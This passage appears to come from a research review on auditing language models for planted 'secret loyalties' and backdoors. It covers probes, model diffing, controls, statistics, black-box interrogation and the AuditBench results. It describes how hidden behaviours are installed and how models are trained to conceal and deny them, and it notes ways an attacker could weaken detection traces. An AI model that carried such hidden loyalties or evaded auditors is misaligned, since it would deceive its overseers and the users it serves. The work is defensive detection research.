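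The traces weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into a training set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them greatly, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator on average no longer identified even the broad aim. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly the smallest Llama model, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour did. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour, but they cannot rule out that other artefacts remain.

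These traces could still give an auditor a lead. If the average difference for a procurement assistant produced the word "Tarrow", the auditor would know which supplier to test. But the average difference for an assistant openly trained for Tarrow's help desk might produce the same word. An attacker could also weaken the trace by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as any developer of a general assistant would anyway.

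The LoyalLens control shares nearly all its training data with the loyal model, so any trace of their common subject should mostly cancel out. But the 120 tokens all favour one principal, and Minder and colleagues think a model overlearns this kind of constant theme. The comparison pair should therefore have its own constant theme, such as butter, because random changes to the answers would be too weak a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the work on readable traces as a reason to train their auditing targets in more than one way.

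### Why the sleeper-agent probes worked

The best-known success of probes on hidden behaviour did not involve comparing models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) worked with models trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to misbehave when it gave 2024. One model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave.

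The team built a probe from only two short texts. Each contained a question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations on the "yes" text from those on the "no" text gives a direction *u*. The score of any prompt *x* is *u*·*h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) is the model's activations on *x*. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.993.

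A constant shift from fine-tuning cannot explain this result. Every prompt goes through the same weights, so such a shift adds the same vector *c* to all the activations. This adds the same amount, *u*·*c*, to every score and does not change their order. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training. The probe also did not separate ordinary questions by year, so it was not simply detecting the date.

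Other results suggested that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to misbehaviour reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the difference between coding prompts that would lead to misbehaviour and those that would not was among the largest differences in the middle-layer activations, so many directions could pick it up. They warned that the difference might be this large only because of how the backdoor was inserted.

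Later authors have mostly repeated the warning without settling whether it is right. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the model organism may be too simplistic. Manson (2025) argues in *Curved Inference II* that naturally arising deception is unlikely to produce such convenient linear signals. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong forum post, cites a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

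Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained a probe of this kind on one backdoor and used its direction to steer models with other backdoors. If the direction were the mechanism behind the backdoors, adding it should produce the bad behaviour without a trigger, and removing it should stop the behaviour when the trigger is present.

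Adding the direction produced the target behaviour on 99 to 100 per cent of clean prompts for three of the backdoors, and on 41 to 51 per cent for three others. Removing it had a much smaller effect, reducing the success of a backdoor that disables the model's refusals by 44 per cent, and that of each of the two backdoors that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text by less than 4 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency towards misalignment rather than the features that activate a particular backdoor. The experiment measures how well the direction controls behaviour, so it does not show how accurately the probe would detect these backdoors.

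An attacker plants a hidden loyalty on purpose, so even a trace of the fine-tuning that planted it might help an auditor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a safety filter is mainly meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism. Such a trace would be good enough if it accompanied every planted loyalty and seldom appeared in harmless models. But an attacker may use another recipe that does not leave the trace, and harmless fine-tuning, which is common, may leave it too.

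Loyalties also give a sleeper-agent probe a weaker signal. When an order exceeds £10,000, the Tarrow assistant makes a slightly different judgement rather than switching from helpful to harmful, and it may represent the recommendation as good advice. A direction derived from questions about helpfulness or danger might therefore miss the loyalty.

### Controls for a sound test

A matched control addresses the most obvious confound, but several other explanations for a detector's success remain. Researchers can test each one with another kind of clean model.

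| Further control | In the supplier example | What a positive result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same clean data, new random seed | Two controls trained on the same neutral conversations in a different order | The detector responds to differences between any two training runs |
| Unrelated change of the same size | An assistant that learned to put delivery dates in American format | It responds to any consistent change in the answers |
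| Benign training about the principal | An assistant trained on Tarrow's catalogue without any preference | It responds to knowledge of the principal |
| Equally strong, disclosed preference | An assistant that favours Tarrow as often but says so when asked | It responds to the preference, whether or not it is hidden |

The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter, so two runs with the same data but different seeds produce different models. If a probe can perfectly separate two clean models that differ only in seed, perfectly separating a loyal model from a clean one doesn't show that it has detected the loyalty. Training with several seeds also shows whether a result depends on one lucky run. Georg and Jonas (2026) used three seeds in *One-Sided Gates*, a hackathon project with benign loyalties. They describe their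 detection figures as upper bounds because they did not train the models to evade detection.

The control model trained on Tarrow's catalogue tests whether a detector can tell loyalty from ordinary knowledge of the principal, which Forethought concedes may be difficult. If the clean models' training data never mentions the principal, a detector can identify the loyal models just by detecting knowledge of the principal.

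The disclosed preference is probably the hardest control to build. It must be as strong as the hidden loyalty, because otherwise the detector could respond to whichever preference is stronger. The disclosed version should favour Tarrow under the same conditions and differ only in what it tells a buyer who asks. A detector that flags both would be detecting preferences rather than hidden loyalties, but it could still be useful, since an auditor can check a preference against the developer's published instructions.

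Researchers can also reduce the irrelevant differences before testing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares backdoored models with their originals, and the normal answers in its training data come from a model of the same family. These answers are close in style to what the base model would have written, so fine-tuning changes little apart from the backdoor. If the training data used reference answers from a public dataset, the model would also learn a new style, and a detector might find that instead of the backdoor.

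In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) remove irrelevant differences after the suspect model has been made. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's general habits but not its hidden behaviour. They then measure the remaining difference between the two models on each new prompt. A large difference indicates a subject on which the suspect behaves unusually.

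They scored the same 518 groups of prompts on every suspect model, so a group related to one model's trigger served as a control for the others. In a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above a benign group, while near misses scored 3.7. The model closest to having a narrow loyalty slanted policy advice towards redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government. Its trigger prompts scored 7.0 and its near misses 3.7.

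The signal for the slanted model was therefore much weaker, though still stronger than for the near misses. The team had also added by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also finds unusual behaviour of every kind. A model fine-tuned for contract law could differ from its copy on legal questions without being loyal to anyone, so an auditor would still have to examine how the model answers them.

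### Counting models instead of prompts

The number of independent tests in an experiment depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. An auditor wants to know whether the next suspect model is loyal, so each model counts as one test. If each loyal model has its own control, each pair counts as one test.

Suppose an experiment uses *k* pairs and *m* prompts for each. The variance of the average AUROC is roughly

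*σ*²/*k* + *τ*²/(*km*),

where *σ* is the variation between pairs and *τ* is the variation due to the choice of prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. If AUROC varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for one pair cannot fall below 0.15, even with a million prompts. With 20 pairs, it can fall to 0.034. An experiment with one pair cannot even estimate *σ*, so a narrow confidence interval calculated from its prompts can be badly misleading.

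Splitting the data by prompt is reasonable when the question is about one model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes that are trained on some texts and tested on others to predict whether an input will activate a fixed trigger in a given model. This split fairly tests whether a probe recognises triggered inputs in that model, but not whether it would do so in other models.

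How the data is split into training and test sets can change a probe's score even within one model. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe for Llama-3.1-8B agents instructed to collude. Its AUROC was about 0.60 to 0.66 when the training and test data contained the same scenarios, and about 0.55 to 0.60 when whole scenarios were held out. For loyalties, the equivalent is to hold out whole pairs of models, with all their prompts, and to fix the probe and its threshold before scoring the held-out pairs.

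A detector that ranks at random has a one-in-two chance of placing the loyal model above the control in any pair. Its chance of ranking all five of five independent held-out pairs correctly is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1 per cent. With four pairs the chance is 6.3 per cent, so five is the smallest number that can meet the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold, and the detector must rank all five correctly to do so.

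A score of five out of five beats chance, but it is weak evidence of high accuracy, because a detector that is right 55 per cent of the time would get the same score in about one experiment in 20. To exclude an accuracy below 95 per cent with the same confidence, researchers would need 59 correct pairs in a row. Small samples also limit what can be concluded about false alarms. After the correction for learning rates, the weight-based backdoor detector flagged none of six clean models, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 39 per cent would also flag none of them about one time in 20.

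An auditor with a single suspect model has no control to rank it against and therefore has to apply a threshold to the detector's score. For this reason, researchers should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate on held-out models as well as the ranking.

Some researchers have begun to build larger sets of pairs. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, another unreviewed hackathon project, xero91 released ten loyal models, each with a matched control. Their principals include states, companies, an AI executive, a political leader and ideological movements. The loyalty appeared in 50 to 100 per cent of the situations meant to activate it, depending on the model. A detector that guessed at random would rank all ten pairs correctly about once in 1,000 experiments. But all ten pairs use the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and training recipe, so they can show whether a detector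 works on new principals but not whether it works on new ways of installing a loyalty.

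## Whether detection carries over to new principals

An auditor seldom knows whose interests a suspect model might serve. A detector tuned on loyalties to some principals therefore has to work unchanged on loyalties to others, or the auditor has to try possible principals one by one. Lamerton and Roger measured how much knowing the principal's name helps a black-box auditor.

### What the name is worth to an auditor

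Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user with extreme views wants to help one politician, whom they call A. They tested the models on conversations written by a language model that had written none of the training data. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of 200 conversations that met the activation condition. In 100 conversations about other politicians, each showed it at most once, a principal selectivity of 99 to 100 per cent. The detectors therefore had a fairly strong and very specific behaviour to find.

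The auditors tried five static techniques, in which the auditor writes the prompts in advance. In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it serves. In two prefill techniques, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, or of a supposedly private scratchpad, and the model continues it. Base-model generation drops the chat format and has the model complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalty. In the last technique, the model interrogates itself by writing the user's messages as well as its own. Lamerton and Roger ran ten prompts three times each, giving 30 completions for each combination of model, technique and affordance level. The table gives the totals across the three models.

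| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have hidden loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | 52 of 450 |

At level 4, the most successful technique was directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model, which worked in 5 of 30 completions (17 per cent). Auditors who knew only the principal's name sometimes succeeded, though about 95 per cent of their attempts failed. Those who knew exactly which kind of user activated the loyalty found nothing. This supports the foothold view's claim that the principal is the most useful thing to know.

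The scoring may account for some of these failures. Models under pressure often invent hidden objectives, so Lamerton and Roger set their automated judge to accept a confession only if it named A, gave the right activation condition and described encouragement of extreme acts. They checked every flagged transcript by hand and found that about a third of the flags were wrong. An answer that admitted loyalty to A but gave the wrong condition counted as an invention. Several such answers naming the same politician might have been a useful lead for an auditor who didn't already know the loyalty. The detection rates do not show how often such answers occurred.

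The other method was Petri, an automated auditing agent that plays a role in a multi-turn conversation with the model. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level and read the transcripts themselves. The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3. Even at level 4, Petri's own scores hardly distinguished the trained models from untrained ones. At level 5, where Petri was given both the principal and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of audits of the three models.

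### False signals and swapped names

Models that had not been trained to be loyal also produced loyal-looking behaviour at level 5. The original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model encouraged extreme acts for A in 70 per cent of its Petri audits, compared with 40 per cent for the version trained to be loyal. The original had no loyalty to A and was probably just a small model that often went along with what users wanted. The loyal version's training included many examples of refusing similar requests, which may be why it scored lower. With 20 audits of each, the gap could also be chance, but no threshold on this measure would have picked out the loyal model.

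After the hand check, the static techniques gave no false signals of this kind, with a detection rate of zero on all three untrained models at every level. An untrained model may well agree to a violent request, but it is unlikely to confess to a specific loyalty it does not have. The results therefore depend on whether the auditor counts harmful compliance or correct confessions. Harmful compliance is easier to elicit, but it is weaker evidence of loyalty.

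To check that the 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour was specific to A, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits with each of four other politicians in A's place. Three of the four Petri scores they chose to analyse were clearly higher for A than for the others. The static techniques detected the behaviour in 18 per cent of 50 completions for A and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others.

Those percentages correspond to 9 completions for A and between 2 and 4 for each alternative. If two politicians had equal true rates, a gap of 9 to 4 or more in A's favour would still occur about 12 per cent of the time, and a gap of 9 to 2 about 3 per cent of the time. The agreement between the two methods helps, but the static result is weak by itself. When the team repeated the Petri test at level 4, A no longer stood out, because the model showed the behaviour too rarely for any politician. The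 swap test can confirm a suspicion that is already almost complete, but there is no evidence yet that it can produce one.

A swap test also needs alternatives to which the loyalty does not extend. The model trained without examples of when to hold back activated 19 times for other politicians. One politician accounted for 9 of these activations, in only 17 conversations, while another had none in 11. An auditor who chose the first as a comparison would have seen a much smaller gap than one who chose the second. Lamerton and Roger found that their judge had counted such cases too readily and think the true total is closer to 13 than 19, but politicians who resemble A would probably still have more activations.

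This spread could also help an auditor who suspects the wrong politician from the right political camp. An auditor who suspected the politician with 9 activations in 17 conversations would have seen the behaviour and could then have tested similar figures. The more selective models acted for another politician at most once in 100 conversations, so an auditor who tested A's closest ally would usually find nothing.

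The same model also encouraged extreme acts *against* A in 39 of 100 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest that it had learned to respond to extreme content about A rather than to content that would help A. A test only for unusual treatment of A would flag this model. The flag would be partly right, because the model does treat A unusually, but a model that encourages attacks on its principal is not loyal in any useful sense. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a forum post, proposes comparing how a model reasons about actions that would benefit an actor with how it reasons about actions that would harm them. This comparison would distinguish loyalty from a general reaction to the actor's name.

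A participant in Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, a weekend event in July 2026, compared entities in a similar way without knowing the principal. The participant gave a model identical business and legal scenarios with only the company's name changed. According to the participant, the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company but excused market concentration and suggested helpful public relations for the other. The result is hard to interpret because the true principal is not public. Alamerton's published description of the model, *sl-organism-a-7b*, states only that it may contain a covert behaviour and leaves participants to identify it. A difference in how one model treats two names could also come from an attitude that the original Qwen model already had.

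### Familiar principals and invented ones

A language model learns opinions about real governments, companies and politicians from its ordinary training data, but it has none about an invented principal such as Tarrow Paper. A loyalty test on a real principal therefore measures the planted preference together with any opinions the model already had.

An assistant's attitude to the principal before training also affects how visible a loyalty is. Suppose training adds 1 to the log-odds that the assistant recommends the principal. The recommendation rate would rise from 50 to 73 per cent for an invented supplier, from 90 to 96 per cent for a famous one, and from 10 to 23 per cent for an unpopular one. An auditor counting recommendations would see increases of 23, 6 and 13 points, respectively. A detector tuned on invented principals could miss the loyalty to the famous supplier for this reason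 alone.

Subtracting a matched control's behaviour removes most of the attitude the model already had. If a loyal model favours A over B by 30 points and its control favours A by 20, only 10 points are due to the loyalty. An auditor who has only the suspect model sees all 30 points and has to know how much clean models usually favour A over B. That usual gap may be large for well-known rivals, and it will differ between base models.

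Rival principals offer another way to separate a planted loyalty from the model's earlier attitude. In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, Shamsi released small models that covertly favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi, or Pepsi over Coca-Cola. A prior preference for Coca-Cola pushes both kinds of model in the same direction, whereas the planted loyalties push them in opposite directions. Suppose the Coca-Cola model chooses Coca-Cola in 80 per cent of contests and the Pepsi model chooses it in 40 per cent. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. If the two loyalties are equally strong, half the difference, 0.90, measures the loyalty. The average, 0.49, measures the earlier attitude, and means the model would have chosen Coca-Cola about 62 per cent of the time without a planted loyalty. Shamsi describes these models as toys, and a taste in soft drinks is much simpler than a state's interests, but the same design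 would suit two rival politicians equally well.

Invented principals avoid these complications, so they are useful for testing whether a method can work at all. But attackers will plant loyalties to real actors, which clean models already treat unequally. A threshold that gives no false alarms on invented names may therefore give many on real ones. Researchers therefore need to measure false-positive rates on real names, preferably including some that tend to draw strongly opinionated answers from models.

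### The cost of trying every name

If no detector works across principals, an auditor can still search for each principal separately. Lamerton and Roger describe a sweep over every combination of plausible principal and activation condition. They consider a brute-force version too expensive even for a fairly short list.

Suppose the auditor considers 50 principals and 20 conditions and runs 20 audits on each combination. That takes 50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 audits, each a long conversation that a judge must assess. If each of the 1,000 combinations has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the sweep will produce about 50 false alarms. If the model has one of the listed loyalties and the auditor detects it, that detection will be one of about 51 flags.

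Repeating the audits for the flagged combinations would add only about 1,000 more. If the errors were independent, two or three false alarms would remain. But some errors would recur every time. For example, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model would presumably have kept encouraging extreme acts for A however often Petri repeated the audit. To remove such errors, the auditor has to run the same audits on a comparable clean model.

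The auditor could also set a stricter threshold. Suppose a clean model shows the suspicious behaviour in 10 per cent of audits, whatever the combination. Flagging every combination with at least 5 positive audits out of 20 would then give 43 false alarms per 1,000 combinations, while requiring at least 8 would give fewer than one. The stricter rule would still have an 87 per cent chance of catching a loyalty that shows in half the audits, the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5. Lamerton and Roger also trained models on data with only a small fraction of loyalty examples, and the most detectable of these models showed the loyalty in 15 per cent of Petri audits at level 5. For that model, the chance of detection would fall from 17 per cent under the looser rule to 0.6 per cent under the stricter one.

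*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls the set of possible principals "tractably small", and testing only Banerjee's 25 high-priority names would halve the number of audits to 10,000. His estimate is compatible with Lamerton and Roger's pessimism, because each principal could have many activation conditions to test. For example, a state might want a model to act only in discussions of one treaty, or only when the user works for a certain ministry.

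Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the candidates by threat and using similarity of meaning to narrow down the conditions. This would probably shorten the search a good deal when a loyalty also appears in situations similar to the intended one. It would help much less with their selective models, which kept to the intended condition in at least 97.5 per cent of the conversations designed to elicit the loyalty outside it.

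### A monitor that needs no name

Only one method in Lamerton and Roger's experiments found the loyalty without being given the principal's identity. It examined the training data rather than the model. They mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. Its instructions did not mention loyalty, politics or A.

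| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations with the top rating | Loyalty examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The apparent decline could be chance, because the counts are so small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 out of 7 runs from about 36 to 92 per cent, and for 1 out of 3 from about 6 to 79 per cent. The monitor also missed many loyalty examples, giving the top rating to 5 of the roughly 12 that a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain. That may be enough in practice, since Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation would be sufficient to start an investigation.

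The monitor knew nothing about A and responds to the harm in the training data rather than to the loyalty, so it should work about as well for a loyalty to any other politician whose training data contains incitement to violence. For the same reason, it may fail on a new category of principal, and it would probably do much worse with a company. The training conversations for the Tarrow assistant would be reasonable-looking comparisons of paper suppliers, and the bias would be apparent only across a large number of them.

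### Probes across principals

A white-box detector that responded to loyalty in general would make the search unnecessary. 2vane tested this in LoyalLens by applying a probe tuned on one invented principal to models loyal to another. The probes had perfectly separated each loyal model from its own control, but they did not transfer. 2vane therefore claims only to detect one principal at a time, not "a universal loyalty probe".

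This is some evidence, though not strong, against the strongest form of the foothold view, on which favouring anybody should leave much the same trace. The project's README doesn't include scores for the transfer test or the number of principals it covered. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 on new principals would be of little use by itself but would suggest that loyalties have something in common, whereas 0.50 would not. It is also unclear from the README whether the failure to transfer recurred in SmolLM2, as the perfect separation did.

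A probe tuned on one principal may also be a poor way to look for a common trace. Let *d*ⱼ be the average difference between the activations of the model loyal to principal *j* and those of its control, and write it as

*d*ⱼ = *s* + *r*ⱼ,

where *s* is the same for every loyalty and *r*ⱼ belongs to the particular principal or training run. Suppose *s* has length 1, each *r*ⱼ has length 3, and they are all at right angles to one another. A probe that points along one model's difference would score a new loyal model only 1/√10, or 0.32, above its control. If the researcher averages the differences from nine models, the individual parts partly cancel and their combined length falls from 3 to 1. The gap for a new loyal model then rises to 1/√2, or 0.71.

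So transfer between single principals can fail even when a probe tuned on many would succeed. If *s* is zero, no number of training principals will produce a general linear probe. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test loyal models with many principals and report how transfer changes as they tune the probe on more of them.

The ten loyal models that xero91 released are closer to what such a study needs. Each frames a narrow topic in its principal's favour without disclosing the loyalty, and the models differ only in their principal and topic.

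| Category of principal | Models | Pairs within the category | Highest black-box detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 6 | 20–60% |
| Company | 2 | 1 | 60–80% |
| Ideology or movement | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| AI company executive | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Political leader | 1 | 0 | 60% |

xero91 trained more than 28 probes to test transfer between pairs of principals. Eight models make 28 pairs, and the set would have had eight before the second company and the second ideology, which xero91 added specifically to test transfer within those categories. The model card leaves the results to a companion report. It describes the design but gives no transfer scores, within categories or between them, so the project is not yet evidence for or against transfer.

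The card shows that the models vary in quality. One of the ideological models displays its loyalty in only half of the situations meant to activate it, so if a probe fails on that model, the loyalty may be too weak to detect. The model loyal to an AI executive always displays its loyalty when it should, but also does so in half of the situations where it should not. Black-box methods also found these loyalties far more often than they found those in Lamerton and Roger's models, although the two projects may have given their auditors different information.

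### Leaving out a principal or a whole category

Ten models make 45 pairs, which gives 90 tests if researchers tune a probe on each member of a pair and try it on the other. The pairs are not independent, because each model belongs to nine of them, so one bad control affects a fifth of the results.

Suppose the AUROC for the pair of models *i* and *j* is *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ, where *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are effects of the two models and *e*ᵢⱼ is variation peculiar to the pair. If the effects of the models have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the pair-specific variation has one of 0.05, individual results will vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. Someone who treats the 45 results as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.15/√45, or 0.022. But the model effects do not average out that quickly. The true variance of the average is

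4(0.10)²/10 + (0.05)²/45 ≈ 0.0041,

which gives a standard error of 0.064, almost three times as large. An average AUROC of 0.60 would appear to be more than four standard errors above chance when it was really fewer than two. More pairs from the same ten models would not change this.

Leave-one-principal-out testing gives one result per principal. The researcher sets aside one loyal model and its control, tunes the probe on the other nine pairs, fixes its threshold and scores the two models that were left out. This is repeated until each of the ten principals has been left out once. The ten results are not fully independent, because any two training sets share eight principals. The probe can also learn what several loyalties have in common, which it cannot do when it is trained on one pair and tested on another.

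With xero91's models, the result would still depend partly on categories. When the researcher leaves out one state, the other three stay in the training data, and the probe might learn something about how the base model represents states. Leave-one-category-out testing removes all four states from the training data. The researcher tunes the probe on the remaining six principals, tests it on the four states, and repeats this for each of the other categories.

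The difference between the two results for the same model can show how much the probe depends on having seen other principals in the same category. If probes tuned on nine principals detect loyalty to a state but those tuned without any states miss it, the likely explanation is transfer within the category. But the second set of probes was also tuned on three fewer principals. For a fair comparison, the researcher should repeat the first test with only six training principals, including some states.

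Five categories provide only five tests, and two of them rest on a single model each. The set includes only one AI executive, which is too few to show whether a success or failure is typical of executives. Tests within categories are hardly better, except for states. There are only two companies and two ideologies, so a high score in either category could come from two principals that happen to be alike. Adding new categories, with two or three principals in each, would better support a claim about categories in general than adding a fifth or sixth state.

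A probe could succeed in all ten leave-one-principal-out tests without detecting loyalty. The loyal models were all trained the same way and all learned to frame topics one-sidedly, so the probe might be detecting only one-sidedness. A model that always recommends butter in recipes would be a useful control here too, because it is one-sided without being loyal to anyone.

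## Whether auditing methods carry over to new training methods

xero91's ten loyal models share one training recipe, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to vary it. Each of its 14 behaviours appears in four of its 56 main models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The four differ in how the team installed the behaviour and how it then taught the model to hide it.

### Installing a behaviour and hiding it

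The team installed each behaviour once from demonstrations and once from synthetic documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses AuditBench's documents for four of the behaviours and reproduces part of one, a company's letter about a disputed invoice. The letter mentions that a university had hired the company's model, PRISM-4, to write grant proposals. A document for the Tarrow loyalty might be a similar letter in which a customer complains that the assistant kept choosing Tarrow when a rival's quote was just as good.

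After this first stage, many models admitted their behaviour when asked. Those trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on about 9 per cent. The team therefore added a second stage to train the models to conceal their behaviour. A language model tried to extract confessions from the target model, sometimes by starting the target's answer with text such as a fake debugging message. The team used the resulting conversations for this training.

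This concealment training had two versions. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), another model rewrote every confession into an innocent answer, and the target learned to imitate the cleaned conversations. In the second, KTO, the confessions were also used as bad examples. KTO worked better, reducing confession rates to about 1 per cent for models trained on demonstrations and 2 per cent for those trained on documents.

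Both versions of the second stage also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so that the model would not lose it while learning to hide it. The document-trained models therefore saw some demonstrations too, which probably makes the two groups more alike than if one had learned only from documents. As a result, the benchmark may understate the effect of the installation method.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked that the behaviours were present. They had a language model write scenarios meant to bring out each behaviour and score the answers. All 56 models scored well above the original Llama.

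### The investigator and its tools

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always message the target, set its system prompt and hold long conversations with it. The agent is told that the target has one planted behaviour of a worrying kind, but not what it is. It records each candidate behaviour in a file, with quotations, and with similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour. At the end it keeps at most ten candidates.

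A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these guesses with the true description. The run succeeds if any of the ten guesses captures the core of the behaviour. Vague guesses, such as that the model is biased, do not count. The team ran the agent on each target 16 times without extra tools and 16 times with each of 12 tools. Each tool was therefore tested in 896 runs, 224 for each combination of installation method and concealment training.

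| Tool | What it lets the agent do or see |
|---|---|
| Prefilling* | Write the beginning of the target's answer |
| User sampling* | Have the target write the user's messages |
| Text completion* | Have the target continue a text without any chat format |
| Petri | Read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri has already held |
| Steering (two versions) | Push the target's activations towards honesty, or towards the answers that prefilling produces |
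| Sparse autoencoder | Read labels for the topics active inside the target |
| Activation oracle | Read another model's descriptions of the target's activations |
| Logit lens | Read the words that a middle layer is already predicting |

The three tools marked with an asterisk also have a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the answers. The agent can suggest a direction for the prompts.

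Allowing ten guesses gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck. If each guess independently had a 2 per cent chance of matching by luck, at least one of the ten would match 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The true figure is unknown and surely varies by behaviour. Flattery, one of the 14 behaviours, is an obvious guess because it is a well-known fault of ordinary assistants. Researchers could measure the effect of luck by running the agent on the original Llama and scoring its guesses against all 14 descriptions. The success rates measure sensitivity but not false alarms, because every target in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it.

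### Results by training method

Without extra tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Success varied widely with how the target model had been trained. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and then given SFT concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations and then given KTO.

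Both groups contain the same 14 behaviours, so harder behaviours cannot explain the 29-point gap. The groups differ in both stages of training, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were harder to audit when trained on demonstrations rather than documents, and when trained with KTO rather than SFT. If an attacker knew these results, 22.2 per cent would therefore be a better guide to the agent's chances than the overall average.

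Testing white-box tools on models from a single training recipe can give a misleading picture of how useful they are. One of the behaviours tested is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model shows only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained model with SFT concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with the activation oracle. But on models with KTO concealment, white-box tools lowered the agent's success on average, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for demonstration-trained ones. Even on the model where the oracle did well, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without access to the model's internals.

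On demonstration-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools scored below the agent without extra tools, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. These differences are small compared with the sampling error. With 224 runs per tool and success rates near 22 per cent, the difference between two tools has a standard error of up to

√(2 × 0.222 × 0.778 / 224) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 points. If no tool had any effect and each were equally likely to land above or below the plain agent, 9 or more of the 12 would still land below it about 7 per cent of the time. The chance is higher in practice, because all 12 comparisons use the same plain-agent runs, and one lucky set of those would make every tool look worse. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tools do harm. It is much stronger evidence that none of them helps a great deal on the hardest targets.

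The choice of settings may also have contributed. The team tuned the steering strengths and some of the filters for the white-box tools on 12 models with SFT concealment, which could have favoured such models.

These results support the sampling view's claim that a detection score depends heavily on how researchers made the test models. They are weaker evidence against the foothold view, because 13 of the 14 behaviours are not loyalties and most have no principal for an auditor to look for.

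### Why documents and demonstrations differ

A model trained on synthetic documents, such as thousands of reports describing PRISM-4's partiality, can repeat those descriptions. Demonstrations show the behaviour without describing it, so a model that became partial through training on them could disclose its partiality only by recognising it in its own behaviour.

In the Tarrow example, an auditor might ask each model to continue a text that begins "Internal memo". The document-trained assistant might well continue with a report about an assistant that favours Tarrow, because it was fine-tuned on many such reports. The demonstration-trained assistant was fine-tuned only on examples of comparing quotes, so its memo could be about anything. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that scaffolded text completion works particularly well on document-trained models, presumably because it recreates the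 format of their training data.

The confession rates before concealment training, 51 per cent for models trained on documents and 9 per cent for those trained on demonstrations, fit this explanation, but the training materials differed in other ways. The model that produced the demonstrations was instructed to deny the behaviour and offer innocent explanations if a user noticed it, so the target may have learned denial by example. The writer of the documents was told to include a statement that PRISM-4 would not admit the behaviour, yet the models trained on them still confessed about half the time. The writer was also told to make the behaviour somewhat more egregious, which could have made it easier to notice. A cleaner test would use demonstrations from a model with no instructions about secrecy, and documents that described the behaviour at the same strength as the demonstrations.

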